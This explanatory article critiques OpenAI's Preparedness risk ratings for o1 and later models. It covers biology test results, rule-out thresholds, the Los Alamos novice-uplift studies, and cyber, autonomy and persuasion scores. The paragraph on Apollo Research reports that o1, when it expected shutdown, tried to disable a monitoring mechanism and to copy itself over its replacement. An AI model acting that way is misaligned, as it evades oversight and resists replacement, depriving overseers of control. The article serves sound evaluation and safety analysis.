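# Critiques of OpenAI's Preparedness Risk Ratings for o1, o3 and GPT-5

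## How OpenAI turned test results into a risk rating

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, publishes a report on safety testing, called a system card, with each major model. OpenAI says the o1 card covers safety evaluations, external red teaming (outside experts trying to make the model misbehave) and tests for dangerous capabilities. From 2024, the cards also included ratings of how much a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI assigns these ratings under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for tracking dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. The first version dates from December 2023, and OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025.

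Critics dispute OpenAI's ratings for o1, a model released in 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering, and for o3 and GPT-5, which followed in 2025. In biology, OpenAI rated o1 Medium and o3 below High. It then gave a precautionary High to GPT-5 and to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI gives this rating without definitive evidence that a model has crossed the High threshold. Critics mainly object that OpenAI published test results and a rating but did not state which results would have changed the rating. Outside readers therefore cannot check whether the results support it.

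### The framework of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers catastrophic risk, which the company defined as the risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or of death or severe harm to many people. Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, explained the motive by saying "We really need to have science" in Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

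OpenAI proposed to track four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion, the power to change what people believe or do; and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself or do AI research without much human direction. Each category had four levels, Low, Medium, High and Critical, and OpenAI defined each level and gave a rationale for it. The ratings together make up the Scorecard.

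OpenAI gave each model two scores in each risk category. For the pre-mitigation score, testers examined the model without safeguards, using prompts or extra training suited to the particular misuse, to see the "worst known case". For the post-mitigation score, they ran the same tests on a version with safeguards. The rules for release and further development depended mainly on the post-mitigation score.

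| Level | What the model offers a would-be attacker | What OpenAI committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Low | About as much as textbooks and search engines | Release allowed |
| Medium | Meaningful help for existing experts in creating a known threat | Release allowed |
| High | Enough for an expert to develop a novel threat, or for someone with basic training to create a threat | No release until safeguards bring the score down to Medium |
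| Critical | Enough for an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or for anyone at all to create a known one; or the model, connected to equipment, completes the work without human intervention | No further development until safeguards bring the score down to High |

Most of the later argument concerns the line between Medium and High, which depends on who the model helps. At Medium the model "increases ability for existing experts in CBRN-related advanced fields". At High it enables "anyone with basic training in a relevant field", and OpenAI's example of basic training was an introductory undergraduate biology course. OpenAI reasoned that helping experts adds limited risk because they already have most of the knowledge, whereas opening the task to beginners "requires drastic action". In biology, the High threshold is therefore roughly the point at which a model could meaningfully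 help a novice create a known biological threat, though the wording differs between the 2023 and 2025 versions of the framework.

OpenAI could release a model rated Medium immediately. It had to hold back a model rated High until safeguards lowered the rating, though it allowed that restricting access to trusted parties might be a sufficient safeguard. A High rating before mitigation also required OpenAI to tighten security so that nobody could steal the model and run it without its safeguards. These commitments were voluntary but public, and they made a High rating burdensome for a company about to launch a product.

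OpenAI's definitions of its risk levels contain very few numbers, though much depends on them. In the cybersecurity definitions, OpenAI offered "more than 2x time saved" on key tasks as an example of what might count as Medium. In model autonomy, it gave the discovery of a twofold gain in computing efficiency as an example of Critical. The CBRN definitions contain no figures. OpenAI called its levels "speculative" and deferred the details of the tests to the Scorecard section, but that section is a template. Under a Low rating for CBRN, for instance, biologists with doctorates do no better on a written task with the model and a search engine than with the search engine alone, but the scores are placeholders, "(X% vs X%)". A few entries under autonomy have a real figure, a success rate of 0%, but OpenAI marked all the specifics as illustrative.

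That is no great fault in a document with "Beta" in its title, and the template has the right form, with a named test, a comparison group and a blank for the number. An early summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, approved of the general practice of tying safety and deployment decisions to test results "in a prespecified way". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, was very happy that the framework existed but found it "very vague" in several places. Both judgements are consistent with the framework, because OpenAI had specified what would follow from each risk level but not yet what test result would put a model at that level.

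### The ratings of 2024

The *GPT-4o System Card*, which OpenAI published in August 2024 for o1's predecessor, rated the model Low in three categories and Medium in persuasion. The overall rating follows the highest category, so persuasion alone raised GPT-4o's overall rating to Medium. OpenAI wrote that it had based the persuasion ratings on "pre-registered thresholds". The term comes from experimental science, where researchers record their decision rules before they see the data so that they cannot change them afterwards.

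To test persuasion in text, OpenAI compared articles and chatbots from GPT-4o with articles by professional writers on selected political topics. The model was no more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve instances, and OpenAI judged that this "marginally crossed into medium risk". OpenAI rated voice Low after tests with more than 3,800 participants, in which the model's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human recordings did, and its conversations 65% as much as human conversations.

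OpenAI did not publish the thresholds in the card. A reader can infer that three out of twelve was enough for Medium, and perhaps barely enough, but not whether two would have meant Low or whether the threshold was based on the number of instances at all. The framework's definition doesn't help much. It defines Medium as persuasiveness "comparable" to typical human-written content, and an effect 78% as large as a human's could count as comparable or not. Still, OpenAI did claim to have set its thresholds for persuasion in advance, a practice critics later asked for in biology.

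A month later OpenAI described a more general procedure in the *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 2024), dated 12 September, which covers o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. OpenAI repeated the description word for word in a second document with the same title (OpenAI, 2024), dated 5 December, which covers o1 itself.

Testers evaluated the model throughout development, with a final round before launch, and used several methods to draw out what it could do. OpenAI's Preparedness team then applies what it calls indicators, which are tests whose results it maps to possible risk levels. One score might correspond to Medium and a higher one to High. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body with members from across the company, receives the results and the levels they imply. When a model meets or seems to be approaching an indicator threshold, the group analyses the data further before it determines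 the level.

A model that passed an indicator threshold was thus studied more closely, and it could keep its old rating if the group found reason to think the score overstated the danger. There is a good case for allowing this judgement, because a written test may be much easier than the real task. But an outsider who wants to check a rating needs both the thresholds and the group's reasons for following or overriding them. OpenAI briefly summarised its reasons under each rating but did not list the indicator thresholds in either card.

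OpenAI also did not always make clear which tests were indicators. It labelled some "contextual" and noted that it did not use the high-school level of its hacking challenges in any risk evaluation. Most of the other tests have no such label, so readers have to guess how much each one counted. OpenAI came closest to giving a numerical threshold in persuasion, where it ranked the models' arguments against human ones and described anything above the 95th percentile as "clear superhuman performance". It had not observed such performance, and it did not say that the 95th percentile was the threshold for a High rating.

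OpenAI's documents also differ slightly on who decides the risk rating. Under the 2023 framework, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Its chair forwards each case to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision and may act without the group, and the board of directors can reverse that decision. The group accordingly "recommended" a classification in the GPT-4o card, but it "determines" the level in the o1 cards. The two wordings may mean the same thing in practice when the leadership accepts the group's advice. OpenAI had also promised in the framework that independent third parties would audit the Scorecard evaluations, either at intervals set by the group or at the request of the leadership or the board.

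The group rated o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 Medium in CBRN and persuasion and Low in cybersecurity and model autonomy. It gave the versions with safeguards the same levels as those without, "to err on the side of caution". Whether OpenAI could release a model therefore depended on its rating without safeguards. If the group had rated a model High, OpenAI would have had to argue that the safeguards lowered the level after all, or hold the model back.

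A medium rating did have some effect. In December OpenAI reported that it had strengthened its safeguards, focusing on CBRN and persuasion because both had recently risen to medium. The public Scorecard had far less detail than the 2023 template. The graphic, which The Decoder reproduced in *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons*, shows only the four categories and a level for each.

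### What a failed test can prove

A Medium rating implies that a model is not High, which requires evidence that the model lacks an ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) identifies a premise on which such claims often rest, that a model that does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. Luca Righetti, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, observed in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) that a model that fails the tests in use is probably safe, but one that passes may still be harmless, since a beginner might not know what to ask it or might lack the manual skill to act on its advice.

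Even a model's failure on a test is reassuring only under certain conditions. Righetti gave two when he applied this logic to o1-preview in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024): the test must be clearly easier than the harmful task it stands in for, and the model must clearly fail it.

Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could coach a beginner through rewiring a house. It gives the model 100 multiple-choice questions about faults in wiring diagrams. Each question has five options, so guessing would score about 20. Qualified electricians score 80. Finding a fault on paper is easier than coaching a beginner through the whole job, so if the model scores 25, the company can rule out the coaching ability. If the model scores 78, the company can no longer use the test to rule out that ability, but it still hasn't shown that the model has it.

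Now suppose the score is 50, which is 30 points below the electricians and 30 points above guessing. People could use the same score to argue for or against releasing the model. A rule-out criterion would settle the matter. This is a result, stated before the test, that would justify concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability, such as "below 40, we conclude that the model cannot do this". The criterion is only useful if the test is well chosen. If the questions had been about the wiring of antique lifts, a score of 25 would not be reassuring, because a person can rewire a house without knowing about lifts.

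The electricians' 80 is an expert baseline, the score that human specialists reach on the same test. A baseline may be a median, an average, a percentile or a consensus score (roughly, the score of the answers the experts agree on as a group), and the choice can reverse the conclusion. In the December card, OpenAI reported a multiple-choice test of the practical knowledge biologists gain from experience. The median expert scored 57%, and the expert consensus score was 80%. Every model in the comparison beat the median expert, but none beat the consensus. OpenAI reported both results and did not state which mattered for the rating.

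A low score must also reflect the model's limits, not a lack of effort by the testers. Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A model that does badly when asked a question once may do much better with ten attempts and the right software. Refusals cause a similar problem because a model that declines to answer looks the same in the results as one that does not know. Testers therefore use a helpful-only model, an internal version trained to answer even unsafe requests. OpenAI made one for its biology tests of GPT-4o.

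In the December card, OpenAI conceded that its tests "should still be seen as a lower bound for potential risks", because more prompting, more training or longer runs might bring out abilities that it had not seen. Ruling out a capability, however, requires knowing the most the model can do. This is less of a problem when a score is far below the threshold. The model that scored 25 on the wiring test, for example, could gain ten points from better elicitation and still fail. But the closer a score is to the threshold, the more the rating depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities.

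There is a more direct approach, which is to test people. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it, and the definitions of Medium and High in CBRN are largely definitions of uplift, first for experts and then for beginners. OpenAI measured it for GPT-4o on written questions about biological threats, assigning experts and novices at random to work with the internet, with GPT-4o, or with the helpful-only version. By Righetti's account of the results, novices scored 20–30% with the internet alone and 50–70% with the model's help. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low in biology all the same. That may well have been correct, given that written answers are not laboratory work, but the card does not include the size of gain that would have meant Medium. (In the o1 cards OpenAI often uses "uplift" in another sense, for a model's improvement over GPT-4o's score, which involves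 no human participants.)

OpenAI's researchers had tried to set such a threshold before. In an earlier design for testing biological risk, experts scored participants' written answers out of ten, and a score of at least 8 counted as a sign of increased concern. The researchers wrote that setting a threshold "turns out to be difficult". Righetti reports that they acknowledged that they had chosen the number fairly arbitrarily and that the scores depended heavily on who was judging.

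## The biology rating of o1-preview and o1, September to December 2024

OpenAI rated o1-preview Medium in biology, a month after rating GPT-4o Low. OpenAI said the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which meets the definition of Medium. It did not reach High because a non-expert would also need "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". OpenAI gave the same reasons for o1's rating in December.

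The evidence that o1-preview helps experts is fairly direct. OpenAI asked 44 biologists to compare answers from its models with answers from human experts, on long questions about biological threats. It took the human answers from the three best that experts with internet access had written for the GPT-4o tests. The biologists preferred the answers from a version of o1-preview without safety training 72% of the time for accuracy and 69.5% for clarity. Six other biology experts worked with the model for a week. All six found it significantly useful beyond what the internet offered, and two said it gave them information they would not have found online.

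In the same comparison, the judges also considered which procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory, and they chose o1-preview's 74% of the time. This result is in some tension with the claim about non-experts, because instructions that are easier to follow would presumably help a beginner. The judges were trained biologists, so a procedure that looked easy to them might still be too hard for a novice, but OpenAI did not discuss what the result implied for beginners.

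The phrase "cannot replace" also sets the wrong test. Under the 2023 framework, a model reaches High if it gives "meaningfully improved assistance" that enables someone with basic training to create a threat, and a chatbot can give such assistance without handling lab equipment. Righetti read the threshold this way. He wrote that a layperson would probably need coaching and troubleshooting to do hands-on work, so OpenAI needed evidence that o1-preview could not provide them.

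OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, were developing tests in a working laboratory that might have supplied such evidence, but OpenAI released o1-preview before it had results to report. In the meantime it relied on written questions, some of which it described as "an early indicator of success with key wet lab tasks" (wet lab tasks involve working with biological samples and chemicals).

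### Three multiple-choice tests

Righetti examined three of these written tests in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, which he published on the blog Planned Obsolescence a month after the release. He checked each test against his two conditions, that it be clearly easier than helping a novice and that o1-preview clearly fail it.

ProtocolQA is a set of troubleshooting questions from the research organisation FutureHouse, which took laboratory protocols and introduced errors or removed details. The model has to choose the right correction from a list. Righetti thought this was harder than many textbook exams but easier than real laboratory work, so a clear failure would have been solid evidence that o1-preview could not help a novice. The final version instead scored 81%, and FutureHouse had reported about 79% for human experts with internet access. OpenAI left the human figure out of the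 card. On 108 questions, a gap of two percentage points is about two questions, so the model and the experts were roughly equal.

The score means that OpenAI could not use ProtocolQA to rule out that o1-preview could coach a beginner, but it does not show that the model could. Righetti added that the experts had internet access and that it was unclear whether the model did. If it did not, it might have scored even higher with a web browser, or with a novice checking its answers.

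The second test covers tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up from colleagues and failed experiments and rarely write down. OpenAI created it with Gryphon Scientific, a company with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work. The answers should be obscure to outsiders, who might have to contact the researchers who wrote the relevant papers to get them. Righetti thought the test was probably harder than ProtocolQA, but he could not say how hard because nobody had published sample questions.

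Here o1-preview scored 69.1% and GPT-4o scored 66.7%. OpenAI wrote that o1-preview had "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o, but the increase looked trivial to Righetti. The 69.1% score also came from the version of o1-preview without safety training. The version with safety training scored 66.7%, the same as GPT-4o.

Righetti thought the biggest problem with this test was that OpenAI gave no expert baseline. Difficult question sets often contain mistakes or disputed answers. In one popular set of graduate-level science questions, only 74% had uncontroversially correct answers. If Gryphon's questions had similar flaws, he argued, a score of 69% might already match human experts. An average could also hide large differences, such as a model doing very well on questions about one pathogen and badly on questions about another.

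OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low and o1-preview Medium, yet their scores on this test differed by at most 2.4 points. The test can hardly explain the difference in rating, and the card doesn't indicate what score would have pointed to High.

Cloning Scenarios, also from FutureHouse, supported OpenAI's case better than the other two tests did. Its questions describe multi-step procedures for copying and joining pieces of DNA and ask about the result, such as the length of the final strand. Human experts use specialised software, typically take 10 to 60 minutes per question and get about 60% right, though FutureHouse believed they could have done better with more effort. Guessing would score 20%. o1-preview scored 39.4%, about halfway between guessing and the experts' score.

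However, OpenAI used only 33 questions, so 39.4% means 13 correct answers. By a standard statistical estimate, the model's underlying accuracy could be from about 25% to 56%. Even the top of that range is below the experts' 60%, so the gap is probably real. Righetti noticed that four of the five results on OpenAI's chart, including GPT-4o's, were exactly 39.4%, and wondered whether something had gone wrong with the measurement. He believed the set had 41 questions, but with 33, scores can only change in steps of about three percentage points, which makes the ties less surprising.

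He mainly doubted the test's relevance. FutureHouse built it to measure whether models could help professional biologists with new research. Some biological threats may involve easier cloning than the questions cover, and others involve none. A model could therefore fail the test and still be useful to a novice.

Righetti also suspected that the set-up understated what the model could do. o1-preview had to answer each question in one go, without the software the experts used, whereas a novice could work through a problem with the model piece by piece. He pointed to the large gains novices had made with GPT-4o on long biology questions, even though GPT-4o alone may have scored close to zero. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the scoring between the two reports.

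The direct evidence on tools did not support Righetti's argument. The US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, gave o1-preview and other models access to tools that included DNA software. This improved their performance on another biology task but had "no clear effect" on the cloning questions, and some models did slightly worse. Righetti reported this himself, but replied that good set-ups can take months to find. For example, a Google security team raised GPT-4 Turbo's scores on a hacking benchmark from roughly 5–25% to 75–100% several months after the model's release by adding specialised debugging tools.

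Another OpenAI test gives some support to this worry about elicitation. OpenAI had its models attempt routine computer tasks that a laboratory assistant might do. When the task was to find a record in a public database, the version of o1-preview with safety training succeeded every time, while the version without it always failed. The version without safety training is supposed to represent the worst case, so its failure probably reflected the test conditions more than a lack of ability. OpenAI concluded from the full set of tasks that models "cannot yet automate" this kind of work.

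Righetti left open whether o1-preview deserved a High rating. He wrote that from these tests "I can't tell if o1-preview meets OpenAI's definition", and that he did not know whether OpenAI could tell either. The model had matched the experts on one test, and another test had no human score for comparison. The model fell short on the third, but that test may have had little to do with the danger. Righetti also wanted a forecast of how much the scores might rise with better techniques. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had estimated a 30% chance that its Claude 3 model could trigger at least one of its hard CBRN tests within three months, but OpenAI published no such estimate.

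Righetti objected to OpenAI's flat statement that its models "do not enable non-experts to create biological threats". The September results would have been enough to support a weaker statement, that OpenAI had found no evidence of this ability. He did not propose treating every passed test as proof of danger. A defender of OpenAI could fairly object that under such a rule, a model would have to clearly fail easy tests to be rated below High, and every capable model would soon be rated High, including many that could not get a beginner through a single experiment.

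Righetti also respected OpenAI's Preparedness team for publishing enough to make the criticism possible, and noted that other companies disclosed much less about their methods. He welcomed the definitions, the move to a Medium rating and the planned laboratory study.

### The December tests

By the time OpenAI published the o1 system card in December, it had changed several of the biology tests. Some of the changes relate to Righetti's objections, though OpenAI did not present them as a reply to him.

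| Test in the December card | o1's result | Human specialists |
|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, now with written answers | Below 42% | Median 42%, consensus 57% |
| BioLP-Bench, short answers on laboratory troubleshooting | 33–34% | Average 38.4% |
| Gryphon's tacit knowledge questions, multiple choice | Between 57% and 80% | Median 57%, consensus 80% |
| Tacit knowledge, 50 questions with written answers | At least 11 points above GPT-4o | No score given |
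| Virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | 59% | No score given |

The change to ProtocolQA matters most. OpenAI kept the 108 questions but removed the answer choices, and it recruited 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience to provide an expert baseline. All the models scored below both the median scientist and the scientists' consensus. The safety-trained o1 scored only 8 points higher than GPT-4o. OpenAI called the new version harder and more realistic, and it seems closer to the real task, since a beginner whose experiment has failed has no list of possible corrections to choose from.

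However, a harder test is less useful for ruling out an ability, because a model that could still help a novice is more likely to fail it. These questions involve "egregious errors" in common protocols, though, and finding one on paper is probably still easier than guiding a novice through days of bench work. The result is therefore better evidence against a High rating than anything OpenAI had published in September. It does not cancel the earlier result, in which o1-preview matched experts when it could see the options, and OpenAI did not explain how it weighed the two.

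Righetti had suggested that OpenAI try other troubleshooting tests, such as BioLP-Bench. The benchmark's creator had found that o1-preview scored 36% and experts about 38%, which Righetti described as "essentially matching" expert performance. OpenAI ran the test for the December card and also got 36% for o1-preview, and slightly less for o1. It wrote that the models "slightly underperform" the experts. Both descriptions are accurate. A gap this small counts for or against a High rating only if someone has decided beforehand how far below the experts a model must score to avoid that rating, and OpenAI published no such figure.

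OpenAI filled the gap that Righetti had found most serious on Gryphon's tacit knowledge questions. His guess that a score of 69% might match the experts was right for the median expert but wrong for the consensus. GPT-4o had beaten the median with 66.7% in September and was still rated Low, so beating the median did not require a higher rating. The card does not show whether a model that beat the consensus would have been rated High.

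The new virology test lacks a human score for comparison, the same fault as Gryphon's test had in September. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied the questions, which combine text and images. o1 scored 59%, 18 points more than GPT-4o, but a reader cannot tell how that compares with virologists' scores. The open-ended tacit knowledge questions have no human comparison either. OpenAI marked that test as contextual and graded the answers against an ideal response.

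OpenAI dropped Cloning Scenarios from its biology results, which left Righetti's question about specialised software unanswered. It was the only one of Righetti's three tests on which o1-preview had clearly trailed the experts. OpenAI also still did not estimate how much the scores might rise with better techniques.

Overall, OpenAI had a better case for Medium in December than in September. It had more tests and more human comparisons, and o1 fell short of at least one expert score on three tests. Yet OpenAI repeated its September sentence about non-experts word for word, which makes it hard to tell how much the tests influenced the claim.

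### Experts who applied the risk levels directly

The critics' main objection, that OpenAI never stated which results would change a rating, applies less to two exercises described elsewhere in the December card. In both, OpenAI asked specialists to judge a version of o1 without safety training directly against the framework's levels, so nobody had to infer a rating from a test score.

For chemical and biological weapons, OpenAI brought in experts from Signature Science, an organisation that specialises in the life sciences and national security. The experts designed 34 scenarios to test whether the model could help create novel threats, and rated its output. They rated 22 scenarios Medium, 12 Low, and none High or Critical. They found that o1 could summarise published literature effectively but did not offer significant uplift in designing threats that were both new and feasible.

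This is good evidence on whether the model could enable an expert to develop a novel threat, since the people using it were experts and the task was to design something new. That was one of the two ways a model could reach High under the 2023 framework. The evidence has little bearing on the other, which was Righetti's concern, where a beginner creates a threat with the model's help.

For radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI recruited nine specialists. They received training on the four risk levels and had to complete a 20-question quiz to confirm that they understood them. They then held 42 free-form conversations with the model and rated each one. OpenAI assigned more experts to review the four conversations rated High or above, and these reviewers lowered each rating to Medium or Low. The final ratings were 32 Low and 10 Medium.

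OpenAI rated the version of o1 with safeguards Low for radiological and nuclear weapons, after the model refused every prompt that the experts had placed at Medium or High. OpenAI acknowledged that it had used no classified information and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the US Department of Energy. It also ran two multiple-choice tests on nuclear and radiological topics, with 222 and 87 questions. o1 scored 70% on the 87-question test, which requires expert and tacit knowledge, but OpenAI gave no human score for either test.

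These exercises come close to providing a rule-out criterion. OpenAI had published the definitions of the levels a year earlier, and the judges could answer "High", as they did four times. A result such as 20 High conversations out of 42 that survived review would therefore have counted against OpenAI's rating. Readers cannot identify such a result for the multiple-choice tests.

But OpenAI did not explain how it got from ratings of single conversations to a rating of the model. It did not say, for example, whether one confirmed High conversation would have been enough to rate o1 High, or whether it would have taken ten. OpenAI also did not publish the reasons for the four downgrades, so outsiders cannot tell whether the first experts had misread the definition or the reviewers had applied a stricter one. Either is possible, because people can reasonably disagree about when assistance is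 "meaningfully improved", as the definition requires.

The review was also lopsided. OpenAI described getting a second opinion on ratings that could stop a product launch, which makes sense, but not on conversations that the first expert had rated Low or Medium. The procedure could correct an expert who overrated a risk but not one who missed it. With only 42 conversations, one or two missed cases might have mattered.

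### The Los Alamos study

None of this evidence came from watching beginners work in a laboratory. On 10 July, two months before it released o1-preview, OpenAI (2024) had announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory that would include such observation. Experts and novices would carry out a harmless laboratory procedure with help from GPT-4o, including its voice and vision features, and the researchers would measure how much the model improved their work. OpenAI said that written tests "do not fully capture" the skills of bench work, since writing down the steps is much easier than performing them correctly on real samples. It also linked the study to its Preparedness Framework. Los Alamos mentioned only experts in its own description of the plan.

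OpenAI's biology results for o1 in December did not mention the study. The first public account of the findings came in July 2025, in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). According to this short summary, which contained no figures, people without expertise had used AI to learn how to engineer bacteria to produce insulin, and the findings showed ways AI could improve novices' skills.

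The figures appeared in December 2025, fifteen months after the release of o1-preview. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) described a pilot with ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The researchers randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet and five to use the internet alone. Everyone had about three days to get a harmless strain of bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, and anyone who failed could try again.

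On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 completed all the steps, compared with one of the five without it. After second attempts, four people with o1 and three without it had completed them. A laboratory analysis confirmed that three people in the o1 group and two in the other group had made the protein.

These differences are too small to show whether o1 helped. If o1 made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded on the first attempt in either group, a random split would still put at least three of them in the o1 group about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledged that the study was too small for statistically significant results and wrote only that the outcome was "consistent with" uplift. The task was also too easy to separate the groups well, because most people managed it without AI. Staff had helped participants who got stuck,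 which made the groups even harder to compare.

The researchers learned more from watching people work. They had first tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and audio, as originally planned. Participants found it distracting, and its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. Text answers from o1 seemed to solve this problem, although some participants complained that the long answers slowed their work. Los Alamos funded the study, but OpenAI provided access to the models, and the researchers thanked two of its employees for technical help.

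The pilot used o1 itself, so it bears directly on the disputed claim that the model could not make up for missing laboratory skills. If anything, the results weigh slightly against that claim, but the procedure was routine and the materials were provided. In *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a University of Virginia commentator with wet-lab training called the direction of the results "suggestive". The commentator also argued that a plausible description can score well on a written test, while even small inaccuracies can make lab work fail. If so, high scores on written tests may overstate how much a model helps a beginner. That would support OpenAI's conclusion about novices, but it would also make the written tests poor evidence for it.

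Studies like this are too slow to run for every new model. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimated that one could take weeks to months, and they recommended running a few large studies whose findings could be the basis for cheaper tests. OpenAI had little choice but to rely on written tests in 2024, but nobody had yet checked those tests against what beginners could do in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* later reported a much larger, preregistered trial whose result favours OpenAI. The trial, which ran from June to August 2025, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone on a series of tasks that modelled work with viruses. Only 5.2% of the people with AI completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. So few people finished, perhaps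 four with AI and five without, that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Still, if models available in mid-2025 gave novices no large advantage, o1-preview probably did not either. OpenAI may well have been right about novices in September 2024, but it did not yet have the evidence to be so confident.

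## The other o1 ratings, and which model was tested

In the December card, OpenAI also rated o1 in cybersecurity, model autonomy and persuasion, and gave it the same levels as o1-preview. Readers soon noticed that o1 often scored lower on the tests than o1-preview, which it had replaced. An OpenAI employee explained that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier version of o1, which raised the question of whether the ratings applied to the model on sale.

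| Category | Rating | OpenAI's reason | Score that would have raised the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | o1 did not do enough to advance the exploitation of real-world security flaws | Not stated |
| Model autonomy | Low | o1 did not do enough to advance a model's ability to copy itself out of its developer's control, improve itself or acquire resources | Not stated |
| Persuasion | Medium | o1 argued about as persuasively as people do, but no better than top human writers | Not stated, though OpenAI called results above the 95th percentile "clear superhuman performance" |

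### The two Low ratings

OpenAI measured hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. It chose more than a hundred, gave the model standard security tools and allowed 12 attempts at each. o1 solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the college ones and 13% of the professional ones. o1-preview solved 50%, 25% and 16%.

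OpenAI concluded that o1 did not "sufficiently advance" the exploitation of real security flaws to reach its threshold for Medium, but it did not say what that threshold was. Because OpenAI excluded the high-school challenges from its risk evaluations, the rating is based on the other two scores. Readers can infer that 25% and 16% were not enough for Medium, since o1-preview was also rated Low, but they cannot tell whether 40% would have been. The 2023 framework's example of Medium was a doubling of speed on key tasks, but a success rate on puzzles does not show how much time a hacker would save.

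The US and UK governments' AI safety institutes also tested a version of o1 before its release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported that o1 solved 45% of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public set drawn from professional-level competitions, given ten attempts at each. The best of the other models they tested solved 35%. On the UK institute's own challenges, o1 solved 79% of those at the technical non-expert level, compared with 90% for the best other model. At the next level up, both models solved 46%.

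These results suggest that o1 was at most a modest advance on models already available, which fits a Low rating. They also show that a percentage means little unless the reader knows which test produced it. o1 solved 45% of one set of professional-level challenges and 13% of another because the sets differ in difficulty. Human teams solved some Cybench challenges in under ten minutes, while OpenAI kept only those that needed "non-trivial exploitation". A useful threshold would therefore have to specify both the score and the set of challenges.

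OpenAI had a clearer argument for the Low rating in autonomy. It chose a few tasks that it thought a highly autonomous model should manage "before reaching a dangerous level of capability", such as renting a powerful computer online or installing another AI model on a server. o1 passed none of them. An automatic grader passed some attempts, but OpenAI's staff read them and found major parts missing. In several, o1 had installed an easier AI model than the one requested. If a dangerously autonomous model must be able to do these tasks and o1 cannot, then o1 is not dangerously autonomous. This argument uses the tasks as a rule-out criterion, but OpenAI did not say whether passing one would have meant a Medium rating.

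o1 did better on shorter tasks. It beat GPT-4o by 18 percentage points on multiple-choice questions based on OpenAI's job interviews for research engineers, and by 10 points on the coding problems. OpenAI cautioned that such questions take about an hour, whereas real research takes months. On MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions, o1-preview won at least a bronze medal in 37% when it had ten attempts, while o1 did so in 24%. On fixing faults in real software, o1-preview scored 41.3% and o1 scored 40.9%.

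Apollo Research, an organisation that tests for deceptive behaviour, examined a related risk by giving o1 a goal, telling it to pursue that goal strongly, and setting up situations in which it could succeed by deceiving its developers. When o1 had reason to expect to be shut down, it tried to disable a monitoring mechanism in 5% of cases. In 2% of cases in another scenario, it tried to copy itself over its planned replacement. Apollo thought catastrophe was unlikely because o1 did not seem capable enough of acting on its own, but Apollo's tests were not designed to measure that ability. That judgement therefore depends on the sort of evidence OpenAI used for its autonomy rating, which would be misleading if the autonomy tests had understated what o1 could do.

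### Persuasion, where OpenAI came closest to a number

For its main persuasion test, OpenAI used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Models wrote replies to existing posts, and human raters scored these and persuasive human replies from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings and calculated how often a randomly chosen model reply would score higher than a randomly chosen human one. It treated this probability as a percentile, which put o1, o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o all at roughly the 80th to 90th.

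OpenAI described results above the 95th percentile as clearly superhuman. A model at the 97th percentile would therefore have cast doubt on the Medium rating, because it would have been hard to reconcile with the claim that o1 "does not outperform top human writers". No hacking score would have cast similar doubt on the Low rating in cybersecurity. Even with the 95th percentile as a reference point, readers cannot tell how OpenAI would have rated a model at the 93rd.

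The other persuasion tests gave mixed results. People comparing short political messages slightly preferred GPT-4o's to those from the version of o1 without safety training, which won 47.1% of the time. But in a game where one model tries to trick another into saying a secret word, o1 did about 20 percentage points better than GPT-4o. OpenAI labelled the game contextual and did not explain how it combined the remaining results into one rating.

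### The version OpenAI tested

The analyst Dylan Patel pointed out on social media that, by OpenAI's own benchmarks, o1 was worse than o1-preview in many ways. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that "some of these benchmarks were not run on the release version of o1". OpenAI had run those on an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training was complete. In another thread, Roon wrote that OpenAI had run the Preparedness tests on a checkpoint "that does not follow instructions as well", and that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

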